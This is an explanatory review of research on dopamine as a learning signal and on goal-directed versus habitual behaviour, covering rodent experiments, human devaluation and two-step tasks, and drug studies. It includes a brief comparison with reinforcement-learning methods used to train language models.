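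The group then stimulated D1 neurons in mice that had never had the odour training and recorded the response of dopamine neurons. Although D1 neurons are inhibitory, the dopamine neurons fired a burst within about a tenth of a second, followed by a period of inhibition. This pattern amounts to adding the newest input and subtracting the input from just before, which is how a temporal difference is calculated. Since the mice were untrained, the wiring that does this must exist before any learning in the task.

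A steady input gives a stricter test. From the recordings, the group estimated a discount factor γ of 0.53 per second. If D1 activity represents value, and a researcher raises it from 0 to 1 for a few seconds without any reward, the TD errors in steps of one second should be as follows:

| Moment | Previous value | New value | TD error with γ = 0.53 | Plain difference (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
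| Stimulation starts | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Stimulation continues | 1 | 1 | −0.47 | 0 |
| Stimulation stops | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With discounting, value should rise as a reward comes closer, so a value that stays flat produces a small, continuing negative prediction error. A circuit that measured only the change in value would return to its normal level in the middle row. The dopamine neurons settled below their normal level, and the drop was larger when the stimulation was stronger.

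To check that the circuit matters for ordinary rewards, the group trained other mice with water and then silenced the nucleus accumbens with a drug. The dopamine response to the predictive odour shrank and the response to expected water grew, while the response to unexpected water barely changed. This pattern would follow if the drug removed the prediction without affecting the reward itself.

After training, the dopamine response to the odour was only about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water. A fully trained TD learner with the same discount factor (0.53 per second) should reach roughly 29%, because stimulation followed the odour 75% of the time, after a 1.5-second delay (0.75 × 0.53^1.5 ≈ 0.29). The group suggests that stimulation on one side of the brain was too weak, or that natural rewards provide something that stimulation does not.

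The mice's behaviour changed little too. They moved their faces more after the odour that predicted stimulation, but in some mice the neurons changed with no detectable change in movement. Kauê Costa, who did not take part, told Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that evidence of altered choices would strengthen the claim that these two cell types form the minimum circuit. Costa also noted that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have contributed. Pan Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) provide part of the missing evidence in a conference abstract, which reports that mice kept adjusting their choices to obtain dopamine stimulation. This result shows that dopamine can guide choice, but not that this circuit computes the error when it does.

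The experiments show that part of the dopamine system can compute something very close to a TD error. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD learning, or even on dopamine. Whether TD error is the right description of dopamine in general depends on how well the alternatives explain the data.

### Looking back from the reward

A TD learner predicts forwards, from a cue to the reward that may follow. An animal could also work backwards, from a reward to what usually came before it. Suppose a bell rings ten times in an hour and food follows each time, but food also arrives thirty times without the bell. The bell predicts food perfectly, but it preceded only a quarter of the food deliveries.

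In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) built a learning algorithm that works backward from reward. It measures whether a cue precedes reward more often than chance, then converts the result into a prediction of reward from the cue. On this account, dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth learning. The quantity it conveys is called the *adjusted net contingency for causal relations* (ANCCR). ANCCR reproduces blocking and many other classic results, so the group designed eleven tests in which it and the TD error should predict different dopamine responses.

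In the simplest test, mice with no experience of experiments received drops of sugar solution without any cue, at random times averaging 12 seconds apart. Under TD learning, the prediction error should be largest for the first drops and then fall slightly as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Under ANCCR, the signal should start low and rise, because the animal at first has no history of rewards to compare with. The dopamine response rose in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the rise did not come from a slowly acquired taste for sugar.

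In another test, the researchers stopped giving sugar after a cue that had predicted it. The mice soon stopped licking in anticipation, but their dopamine neurons kept responding to the cue, whose value should have fallen to zero. In a third test, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the reward. According to the standard TD account, this should have stopped any value from passing back to the first cue. But every mouse still learned the task, and dopamine neurons developed a positive response to the first cue.

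As Jeong and colleagues acknowledge, results that seem to contradict TD theory may not rule it out. The theory's predictions depend on how the animal divides the world into situations, which nobody can observe directly, so a theorist can fit a great many results by choosing the division.

A later experiment shows that the choice can matter. Researchers gave mice extra rewards between trials. Dopamine responses to the original cue fell when these rewards came without warning, but stayed the same when a different cue announced them. TD learning explains both results if the waiting time between trials counts as a situation with its own value. Unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable, so the original cue is less of an improvement over waiting. When the rewards are announced, the cue that announces them gains the value instead. The researchers concluded that ANCCR did not fit their data.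 By contrast, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, weakened the link between one cue and its particular reward and found that a causal model fitted the dopamine responses better than a standard TD model.

The Harvard circuit is compatible with either theory, so it does not settle the dispute. Its D1 neurons and dopamine neurons compute the difference between the value of the current situation and that of the previous one, but Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa that ANCCR also involves such a difference.

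### Dopamine as a learning rate

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, question a different assumption, that the animals in these experiments are learning values. They gave thirsty mice sweetened water 1.5 seconds after a tone began, whatever the mice did. This was Pavlovian learning by the usual definition, but over about 800 trials the mice still got faster at collecting the water, by preparing for it during the delay and reacting more quickly when it arrived.

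The researchers modelled this as direct improvement of the policy. After each trial, the model compares how long the mouse took to reach the water with how long it expected to take. This performance error determines how the policy should change, while the dopamine-like signal determines only the size of the change. For example, if the error shifts the policy towards earlier licking, a larger dopamine response makes that shift larger.

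Among simple models with the same number of adjustable parameters, those that learned a policy fitted the data from the nine mice better than those that learned values. In the full model, using dopamine as the error instead of the learning rate led to worse final performance. Differences between the mice in their dopamine responses to water at the start of training predicted how they behaved hundreds of trials later, but not how strongly the tone came to evoke a value-like response. Stimulating dopamine neurons at natural strength had several further effects that are consistent with dopamine acting as a learning rate but not with value learning.

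Brief inhibition of dopamine neurons seems to do more than slow learning, which is hard for the learning-rate account to explain because a learning rate, unlike a prediction error, cannot be negative. The mice also had an unusually simple task, which was learning to drink promptly. A learning-rate signal may be enough for that task without explaining how an animal compares two options of different value.

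### Prediction errors without value

Some dopamine neurons seem to compute an error in predicting actions, regardless of how good the outcome is. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go to one side after mostly low tones and to the other after mostly high ones. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and hardly responded to reward.

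The group interprets this signal as an *action prediction error*, the action taken (counted as 1) minus how strongly the situation predicted it. If a mouse turns left after a low tone and its circuits predicted that turn at 0.6, the error is 0.4. After much practice, the prediction is close to 1 and the error is nearly zero. Consistent with this, the recorded signal shrank as the mice learned, was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the familiar tones. Making the reward larger or smaller than usual did not significantly change the signal.

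Stimulating dopamine in this region during the choice, but not at the time of the reward, gradually biased the mice towards repeating the same response to the same sound. Stimulation did not make the mice move more or differently when they explored an open space, which suggests that the signal strengthens associations rather than driving movement.

A learner that only repeats its past actions can't discover which response is correct. In simulations, a model with action prediction errors alone kept choosing left and right equally often. A model with reward prediction errors learned the task, and one with both learned it faster. Once reward has made the correct response common, repetition makes it stable. Greenstreet and colleagues propose that this repetition-based learning is a source of habits, since an association that never stored an outcome's value would not weaken when the outcome lost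 that value.

Dopamine neurons also respond to surprises that leave value unchanged. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, changed either the number or the flavour of the drops that rats received. Dopamine neurons fired more in response to both extra drops and a new flavour. A single number for value cannot represent an error in the predicted flavour.

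Rats can learn that one neutral cue follows another before either is linked to food. If the second cue later comes to predict food, they respond to the first one too, although it was never paired with food. *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations* (2017) reports that suppressing dopamine neurons between the two neutral cues prevented this learning. When the researchers blocked the learning by adding a cue that already predicted the second one, activating the neurons restored it. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), Costa, Shimbo and colleagues recorded dopamine release during similar training and found that it correlated with errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward.

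*The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reviews such findings and questions the assumption that dopamine plays no part in learning the value-neutral features of rewards. The findings still support a prediction error and broaden the evidence for one, but they weaken the idea that the error is a single number about reward. Some theorists keep TD learning by proposing that different dopamine neurons predict different features. Others think dopamine helps the brain learn both stored values and the model used in model-based control.

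### Why dopamine ramps up before a reward

Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens often climbs steadily as an animal approaches a goal it knows well, a pattern called a *dopamine ramp*. This is unexpected if dopamine signals prediction error, because a well-trained animal should have no such error on the way to a fully predicted reward.

Dopamine ramps could reflect value itself, or motivation, since both rise as the goal gets closer. Experiments in virtual corridors provide evidence against the value interpretation. When researchers suddenly moved a mouse forward in the corridor, dopamine jumped briefly, and it jumped further when the mouse skipped a greater distance. A value signal would have risen to a new level and stayed there. A TD error would produce a brief response that depends on the size of the change. TD learning can also produce ramps if value rises more and more steeply near the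 goal.

Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found dopamine ramps only when the pause between trials was short compared with the trials themselves. Explanations based purely on distance from the goal cannot easily account for this result.

A 2026 account attributes ramps to two systems that learn at different speeds. A model-based system can infer how valuable each place is after very few visits, while a model-free system updates its stored values slowly. The inferred values help to train the stored ones through the error:

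δ = r + γ × (mixture of inferred and stored value of the new place) − stored value of the previous place

Suppose a corridor has four places, A to D, and a reward of 1 follows D. With γ at 0.8, the correct values are 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 and 1. The model-based system already computes them, the stored values are all still zero, and the mixture weights the two equally.

| Move | Error early in training | Error when stored values are correct |
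|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.8 × 0.32 − 0 ≈ 0.26 | 0 |
| B to C | 0.8 × 0.40 − 0 = 0.32 | 0 |
| C to D | 0.8 × 0.50 − 0 = 0.40 | 0 |

The errors form a ramp, which disappears once the stored values match the inferred ones. If the prediction that the equation subtracts also included the inferred values, every error on the way to D would be zero from the start, and the stored values would be learned more slowly than with no inferred values at all.

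This account fits several observations. Dopamine ramps appear after an animal's first few encounters with a reward in a new place, fade over long training and return when the rewards move. A change in reward at a goal alters the ramp on the next visit even when the animal arrives by another route, which values stored for that route could not explain. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors in a common framework* also supports the account, because it found that dopamine neurons reflected values that rats could only have inferred. So far the account rests on simulations of earlier recordings, and it does not explain how the brain infers the values or decides how much weight to give them. If it is right, a TD-like signal in the striatum is not evidence that an animal is purely model-free.

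### Effort, wanting and liking

If dopamine were purely a training signal, like the advantage in language-model training, raising or lowering it would not change an animal's behaviour until the animal had learned from it.

Several findings suggest that dopamine also has an immediate effect. Rats begin a trial sooner when recent trials have brought more reward, and dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens rises with the recent rate of reward. This evidence is correlational, but *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* (Halbout, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that inhibited dopamine pathways. A cue for food normally makes a rat press a food lever more, even if the rat has never encountered the cue and lever together. Inhibiting the pathways reduced this extra pressing but did not stop the rats from collecting food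 they had earned.

Researchers on addiction draw a related distinction between *wanting*, the pull that makes an animal pursue something, and *liking*, the pleasure of having it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum. The rats no longer sought food and would have starved if they had not been fed. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats made the same facial movements as normal rats. Dopamine therefore seems to matter much more for wanting than for liking.

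An animal's willingness to work for stimulation is similarly ambiguous. In *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens* (Cole, Robinson and Berridge, 2018), mice could touch a metal spout to switch on their own D1 neurons, and they did so intensely. A strong urge, a strongly learned response, enjoyment of the result, or some mixture of these could explain the behaviour. Schultz warns that neither pleasure nor desire is easy to measure objectively in animals. He also objects to the theory that dopamine makes cues attractive, arguing that it conflicts with the evidence about learning.

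Attempts to produce wanting by briefly stimulating dopamine neurons have had mixed results. Dudman reports in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* that stimulation at the time of a reward could establish and maintain reward-seeking. The same stimulation in place of a cue did not trigger reward-seeking, even when it was stronger than natural dopamine activity. Long (2025), in *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, reconsiders the idea that dopamine has separate roles in learning and in immediate performance. Much of the evidence that dopamine affects motivation comes from removing it or suppressing it for long periods, while many of the negative results come from adding short bursts. An animal may need a certain background level of dopamine to exert itself, even if each burst does not trigger effort.

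### Counterparts in language-model training

In all these accounts, dopamine helps change what an animal does later, and the brain compares something with an expectation or a baseline. The accounts differ over what the brain compares and whether dopamine signals the result, so each implies a different counterpart to dopamine in language model training.

| Account | What dopamine conveys | Nearest counterpart |
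|---|---|---|
| TD error | Whether prospects have just improved or worsened | TD error from the critic in PPO |
| Causal contingency (ANCCR) | Whether an event's cause is worth learning | None in PPO or GRPO |
| Adaptive learning rate | How much to learn from a trial | Step size, η |
| Action prediction error | How unexpected the chosen action was | Error in predicting the next token |
| Errors beyond value | How an event differed from what the animal expected | Partly the error in predicting the next token |

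If the temporal-difference (TD) account of dopamine is right, the brain and a model trained with PPO share a learning signal in a fairly strict sense. This does not hold for models trained with GRPO.

ANCCR, if correct, would weaken the analogy the most, because neither PPO nor GRPO starts from a reward and searches memory for events that precede it more often than would be expected by chance.

Coddington and colleagues based their learning-rate account on REINFORCE, which belongs to the family of methods from which PPO and GRPO descend. If this account is right, a mouse learning to drink promptly resembles a language model in training more closely than the TD account implies, because both adjust a policy directly. Dopamine, however, would correspond to the learning rate rather than the advantage.

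Dopamine could signal action prediction errors in one part of the striatum and reward prediction errors in another, so action prediction errors weaken only the claim that all dopamine signals serve the same function. The closest equivalent in language-model training is supervised fine-tuning on a model's own outputs, without scores. Both strengthen existing behaviour, which is why the simulated mice could not learn the task from action prediction errors alone.

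The evidence that dopamine affects motivation weakens the analogy, whichever account of learning is correct. A drug that suppresses a rat's dopamine can make it work less hard the same day for food it already knows how to get, whereas deleting the critic and the reward model after training would not change a language model's next answer.

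## Goals, habits and dopamine in human experiments

Someone who opens the fridge on coming home may want something to eat, or coming home may simply trigger the movement. Psychologists in the tradition of Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine distinguish these cases by two criteria for goal-directed action: the person knows what the action leads to and currently wants that outcome.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes two tests of these criteria, outcome devaluation and *contingency degradation*. In contingency degradation, the outcome stays attractive but the action no longer affects whether it arrives. Suppose a rat's lever press brings a food pellet 10% of the time, and doing nothing never brings one. The experimenter then starts delivering pellets 10% of the time when the rat does nothing, too. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, but pressing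 no longer makes a pellet more likely, so a rat that knows this should press less.

A drop in pressing after contingency degradation doesn't prove that the rat knows how pressing affects food delivery. A model-free learner could also press less, because with experience of the new arrangement it would gradually come to value doing nothing as highly as pressing. Devaluation tests can rule out such relearning, and the human experiments described here rely on them.

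### Devaluation in rats and people

Adams and Dickinson developed the standard devaluation test in rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. In their home cages, away from the lever, they then eat pellets until they are full, or eat some and receive a drug that makes them feel sick. Finally they return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

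The test works only if pressing the lever delivers no pellets. If pellets still arrived, a rat could press, taste a pellet it now disliked and learn to stop, as a model-free learner would. Without pellets, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that it no longer wants them. Because any rat presses less once food stops coming, researchers compare pressing for the devalued food with pressing for food the rats still want.

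Rats press less for the devalued food after moderate training, but after extensive training they keep pressing, which researchers call a habit. The usual explanation is that each rewarded press strengthens a direct link between the box and the pressing movement, until that link outweighs the rat's knowledge of what food pressing produces.

Studies of rats with brain damage support the idea that separate systems control goal-directed and habitual behaviour. According to Dolan and Dayan, damage to the inner part of the dorsal striatum makes habits appear early, whereas damage to the outer part keeps behaviour goal-directed even after long training. A general loss of memory or motivation could hardly explain these opposite effects.

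In *Determining the Neural Substrates of Goal-Directed Learning in the Human Brain* (2007), Valentin and colleagues adapted the test for people. Participants learned two actions, each of which led to a different food. They then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more of it, and chose between the actions again without receiving either food. Dolan and Dayan report that participants chose the action for the devalued food less often, so their behaviour was goal-directed by the same standard as that of moderately trained rats.

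The experiment used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The signal in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, fell for the action that led to the devalued food. This suggests that the region tracks how much a person currently wants the outcome of an action, though a scan cannot show that the region causes the choice.

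### Failed attempts to train habits

If people resemble rats, more training should make them less sensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues reported this in 2009. Sixteen participants trained for one day and 15 for three days, pressing keys for two snacks when they saw abstract patterns on a screen. They then ate their fill of one snack. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not. Activity also increased over training in the rear of the putamen, which roughly corresponds to the outer dorsal striatum of a rat.

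In 2018, this was still the only experiment to have shown the effect of extensive training in people. That year, de Wit and colleagues reported that their own five attempts, made between 2011 and 2016, had all failed.

In the first experiment, 74 students could avoid mild electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal in time. One group had two practice trials with each warning signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Someone acting from habit should still press the pedal in response to that wrist's warning signal. Students with the longer training were no more likely to do so.

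The second experiment used a loud noise instead of shocks, and the third used rewards. Thirty-three repetitions are far fewer than the thousands behind an everyday habit, but the last two experiments repeated Tricomi's task with its three days of training and found no effect either. Each group in the five experiments had at least 24 people, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of Tricomi's.

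Two other groups then repeated Tricomi's experiment, one at several sites and the other with participants in a scanner, as in the original. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reports that both again found no effect of extra training. In both studies, most participants hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation, whether they had trained for one day or three. Both groups concluded that one day of training on the task is enough to create habits, so more training has no further effect.

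Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected instead that many participants still wanted the food. Someone who is full can save snacks for later, and nobody in these experiments had to eat what they earned, so the researchers used money instead. Their 107 participants earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both worth the same amount, and then read that one of the two would now reduce their pay. The minimal-training group had completed two blocks of training on one day, and the other group had completed twelve blocks over three days.

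Most people now stopped responding for the outcome that cost them money, and the length of training again made no difference to the average change in responding. Statistical clustering put 71 of the 107 people in a group that clearly adjusted. This group contained 77% of the people with long training and 56% of those with short training, the opposite of what habit theory predicts. Those who adjusted less tended to rate the devalued outcome as less unpleasant, and some had probably misunderstood the instruction. The researchers found a similar link between ratings and behaviour when they reanalysed data from the two earlier groups.

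The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so imperfect devaluation cannot account for all the differences between people. It is still a serious problem when classifying a particular person's behaviour as habitual, because a participant who keeps pressing for a snack they plan to eat later is acting for a goal.

None of this shows that people lack habits. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people may form habits and then override them when given a reason to. Experiments with time pressure support this. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe a task in which people responded from habit when they had to answer very quickly but chose correctly when they had longer to prepare. Passing a devaluation test therefore shows that knowledge of the outcome controlled the response on that occasion, but the person may still have had a habit.

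### Other explanations for insensitivity to devaluation

Even when devaluation works, a person who fails to adjust may have an unusually strong habit, unusually weak goal-directed control, or both. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, call this ambiguity the key limitation of the test. It matters for psychiatry because people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on such tests. De Wit and colleagues found that the amount of training had little effect on healthy people's results, and they take this as a reason to attribute the patients' failures to weak goal-directed control instead of overactive habit learning.

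Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) go further in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* and show that a learner with no habits can fail the test. Their theory builds on the idea that animals sort their experiences into groups, each with its own rules, and then work out which group currently applies. Similarly, a person might learn that a café is terrible on Mondays, when a different cook is working, and still go there on Fridays.

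Suppose a good pellet is worth 1 and a sickening one −1, and that a rat became sick in its home cage. After long training, the rat might be 90% sure that the pellets in the lever box are separate and still good. Pressing the lever then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so a rat that plans perfectly will press. After short training, it might be only 40% sure. The expected value is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, so it will stop pressing.

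To confirm that devaluation has worked, experimenters commonly offer the animal the food and check that it refuses to eat. The learner in this theory also refuses. If an animal refuses the food but keeps pressing, that would normally suggest that it knows the food is bad and presses from habit. Garrett and colleagues' account explains this behaviour with planning alone, and also predicts that overtraining and changes of surroundings will matter, as they do in the laboratory.

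This theoretical result does not show that overtrained rats reason in this way, and the lesion evidence still favours two systems. But the result does mean that insensitivity to devaluation is not enough to infer a habit, because an animal may persist due to a mistaken prediction about that particular place. To identify a habit, a researcher has to show that the outcome no longer appeals in the situation where the action occurs, and that the animal or person expects the action to produce it there.

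### The two-step task

Devaluation gives a researcher one chance to see a person adapt. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that gives about 200 such chances. On each trial, a participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and choosing B reverses these probabilities. Each screen offers two further options, each with its own chance of paying out money.

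The 70% and 30% probabilities stay fixed, but the chances of a payout drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning. The most informative trials are those where the first choice leads to the less likely screen. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly lands on blue and wins.

For simplicity, let each screen have a single value. All values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. A model-free chooser credits the win to the action that came before it. The value of A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, B stays at 0.5, and the chooser picks A again.

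A model-based chooser uses the win to update the value of blue, which rises to 0.75, and then works out what each symbol is likely to lead to:

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The model-based chooser therefore switches to B, which it did not choose and which has not just earned anything. Blue has become more attractive, and B is the more reliable way to get there. The same calculation for the other possible trials gives the full set of predictions:

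| After choosing A | Model-free values of A and B | Model-free choice | Model-based values of A and B | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink (common), win | 0.75 and 0.5 | A | 0.675 and 0.575 | A |
| Blue (rare), win | 0.75 and 0.5 | A | 0.575 and 0.675 | B |
| Pink (common), no win | 0.25 and 0.5 | B | 0.325 and 0.425 | B |
| Blue (rare), no win | 0.25 and 0.5 | B | 0.425 and 0.325 | A |

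Model-free and model-based choosers differ only after rare transitions. A model-free chooser repeats any choice that led to a win. If the win followed a rare transition, a model-based chooser becomes less likely to repeat the choice.

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people and found both patterns in their choices. People were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, but the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. In a model that mixed the two kinds of value, the median weights were 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based values. Individuals varied widely, and only 10 of the 17 showed the reversal after rare transitions.

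The brain scans were more surprising, because the signal in the ventral striatum fitted a mixture of model-free and model-based predictions. This region receives much of its dopamine from the neurons that best match the TD error, so one might expect its signal to reflect only model-free predictions. People whose choices were more model-based also had more model-based signals, although differences in choice accounted for only about 28% of the variation in those signals.

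An fMRI signal from the striatum reflects cortical input and local activity as well as dopamine, so the model-based part may not come from dopamine. But it is consistent with the recordings in rats, where dopamine neurons reflect inferred values. Daw and colleagues suggest that a model-based critic might train a model-free actor. A person would then work out a good action by planning, store the result, and could later repeat the action without planning again.

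### How the two-step task relates to habits

Gillan and colleagues tested whether performance in the two-step task predicts how people respond to devaluation. Their 90 participants played two versions of the task side by side, one for gold coins and one for silver, and each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, they learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so any more coins of that kind would be worthless. Someone acting for the money should then stop paying to play that version.

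People who had shown more model-based learning were better at stopping, and an experiment with 95 new participants confirmed this link. The strength of people's model-free learning made no detectable difference. Those who kept paying seemed to do so more because they lacked a plan than because they had a strong habit. Researchers commonly explain goal-directed action by model-based control and habits by model-free learning, and these results support only the first explanation.

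A low model-based score in the two-step task does not show that a person is unable to plan, because they may have reasonably decided that planning was not worth the effort. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning did not improve accuracy on Daw's version of the task. The payout chances drift slowly and stay fairly close together, so someone who plans on every trial may earn no more than someone who repeats what worked last time.

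### Dopamine drugs and learning from reward

Researchers can use light to switch individual types of neuron on and off in mice, but in healthy people they mostly have to rely on drugs. Two examples are L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, and haloperidol, which blocks D2 dopamine receptors. Both act for hours and throughout the brain, so they cannot imitate the brief burst of firing that follows an unexpected reward. If a drug changes behaviour, this shows that dopamine has some causal role, but gives much less information about which signal is responsible.

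In the best-known experiment, reported in *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans* (Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues, 2006), participants took either L-DOPA or haloperidol and learned by trial and error which symbols won money and which lost it. *Impulse Control Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* gives the doses as 100 mg of L-DOPA and 1 mg of haloperidol. Compared with the haloperidol group, the L-DOPA group more often chose the symbol most likely to win and had a larger prediction-error signal in the striatum. *Reinforcement Learning and Dopamine in Schizophrenia* points out that the drugs did not change how well people learned to avoid losses.

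This result fits the idea that dopamine carries a prediction error that drives learning, but it came from only 13 people per drug. *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* also notes that the signal was larger under L-DOPA than under haloperidol, but not larger than under placebo, so haloperidol could have caused most of the difference.

Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023), in *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, tried to repeat the finding with 31 men. Each man took 150 mg of L-DOPA, 2 mg of haloperidol and a placebo in separate sessions. The men earned an average of 39.7 rewards on L-DOPA, 39.6 on haloperidol and 40.8 on placebo, and the scans did not show the earlier difference in prediction errors. The researchers think that leaving out the symbols that lost money contributed to the failure. The doses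 were also higher than in 2006.

Both drugs did lower the men's decision threshold, which is the amount of evidence a person gathers before committing to an option. L-DOPA and haloperidol are supposed to have opposite effects on dopamine, but there is a plausible reason they had the same effect here. Some D2 receptors sit on the dopamine neurons themselves and limit the neurons' dopamine release. A low dose of haloperidol may mainly block these receptors, and so raise dopamine in the striatum. If so, comparing L-DOPA with haloperidol is not simply comparing more dopamine with less.

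Evidence that dopamine causes reward learning in people is thus weaker than the evidence from stimulating neurons in animals. Chakroun and colleagues' result also illustrates that a drug can change people's choices by affecting how they choose, without changing what they have learned.

### Dopamine drugs and planning

If dopamine served only the model-free system, extra dopamine should make people in the two-step task follow past wins more closely. In *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012) gave 18 healthy men 150 mg of L-DOPA in one session and a placebo in another, about a week apart. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew which one was given in which session. Each man completed 201 trials about an hour after taking the drug or placebo.

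L-DOPA made choices more model-based. The weight on model-based values rose in 14 of the 18 men, but the drug had no detectable effect on how quickly they learned or on how strongly a win by itself led them to repeat a choice. It also did not change learning in models that used separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, or in models that replaced the usual model-free learner with an actor-critic.

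The shift toward planning was strongest after trials without a win. One explanation is that disappointment prompts people to reconsider, and dopamine makes it easier to switch to planning. Another is that dopamine improves working memory and reasoning, which planning needs. Wunderlich and colleagues could not exclude a third possibility, that knowledge of the transitions influences what the model-free system learns from each outcome, making its stored values look model-based.

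Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so it allows a test of what happens when dopamine is reduced. Sharp and colleagues gave the two-step task to patients on and off their usual dopamine medication, and to healthy people of similar age. Patients off medication were less model-based than the healthy group, and medication reduced this deficit. Model-free learning did not detectably differ. The comparison of the same patients on and off medication is more convincing than the comparison with healthy volunteers, who differ from patients in many ways. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* (Lan and Browning, 2022) reviews this work alongside the L-DOPA studies.

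The largest of these experiments, reported by Mikus, Korb and colleagues (2022) in *Effects of dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism on the trade-off*, had 112 healthy volunteers. Of these, 38 took 400 mg of amisulpride, which blocks D2 and D3 dopamine receptors, 39 took 50 mg of naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and 35 took a placebo. Everyone completed a version of the two-step task before the dose and again about four and a half hours after it.

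In this version, each trial offers one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a green planet, where participants collect points. Suppose a ship from the first pair takes someone to the red planet and earns 5 points. If the second pair appears next, a planner will choose the ship that flies to red. The 5 points give a model-free chooser no reason to prefer that ship, because a different ship earned them. This design rewards planning, and participants who planned more earned more points.

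Amisulpride increased the weight on model-based values by an estimated 0.76 standard deviations compared with placebo (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.46). Naltrexone had no clear effect. Opioid receptors contribute to the appeal of addictive drugs, so this contrast suggests that the shift towards planning did not result simply from making reward less appealing.

The behaviour behind the estimate is harder to interpret. On trials where the second pair followed the first, amisulpride barely improved people's use of the previous result. It mostly made them less likely to repeat a successful choice when the same pair came up again, where planning offers no advantage. In the researchers' model, part of this effect comes from more exploration and part from a change in the balance between planning and repetition. The size of the shift was also unrelated to the drug level in a person's blood, which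 complicates the causal interpretation.

L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, and amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, both make people more model-based. One possible explanation is that amisulpride also raises dopamine release, in the same way as a low dose of haloperidol. Mikus and colleagues favour an explanation involving the prefrontal cortex, where D1 receptors help to hold information in mind and D2 receptors tend to disrupt it. Blocking D2 receptors would then protect the information needed for planning. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, knowing whether a drug raises or lowers dopamine is not enough to predict its effect.

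Not every experiment has found more planning under L-DOPA. Deserno and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*, used a related task in which people sometimes had to infer which earlier choice had led to a reward. L-DOPA did not change the general influence of the model-based or model-free system on choice, but it helped people use their model-based knowledge of the task to decide which stored model-free value a reward should update.

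Deserno and colleagues conclude that two-step experiments have so far given no compelling evidence that dopamine directly affects model-free learning in people. They caution that the rewards in these tasks keep changing and model-free learning is slow, so it may not have time to build up values for a drug to influence. Finding no effect in these tasks does not refute the animal evidence that dopamine bursts reinforce actions.

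The drug studies and the striatal signals in Daw's experiment together show that dopamine in people is not confined to the model-free system, so "dopamine-driven" does not mean "trained by stored reward". For example, someone who hears that a new bakery has opened and walks there for the first time has no stored reward for that route. Dopamine may still help them hold the directions in mind and judge that the walk is worth making. The walk is goal-directed by the two criteria, since they would stay at home if they were full or learned that the bakery was closed.

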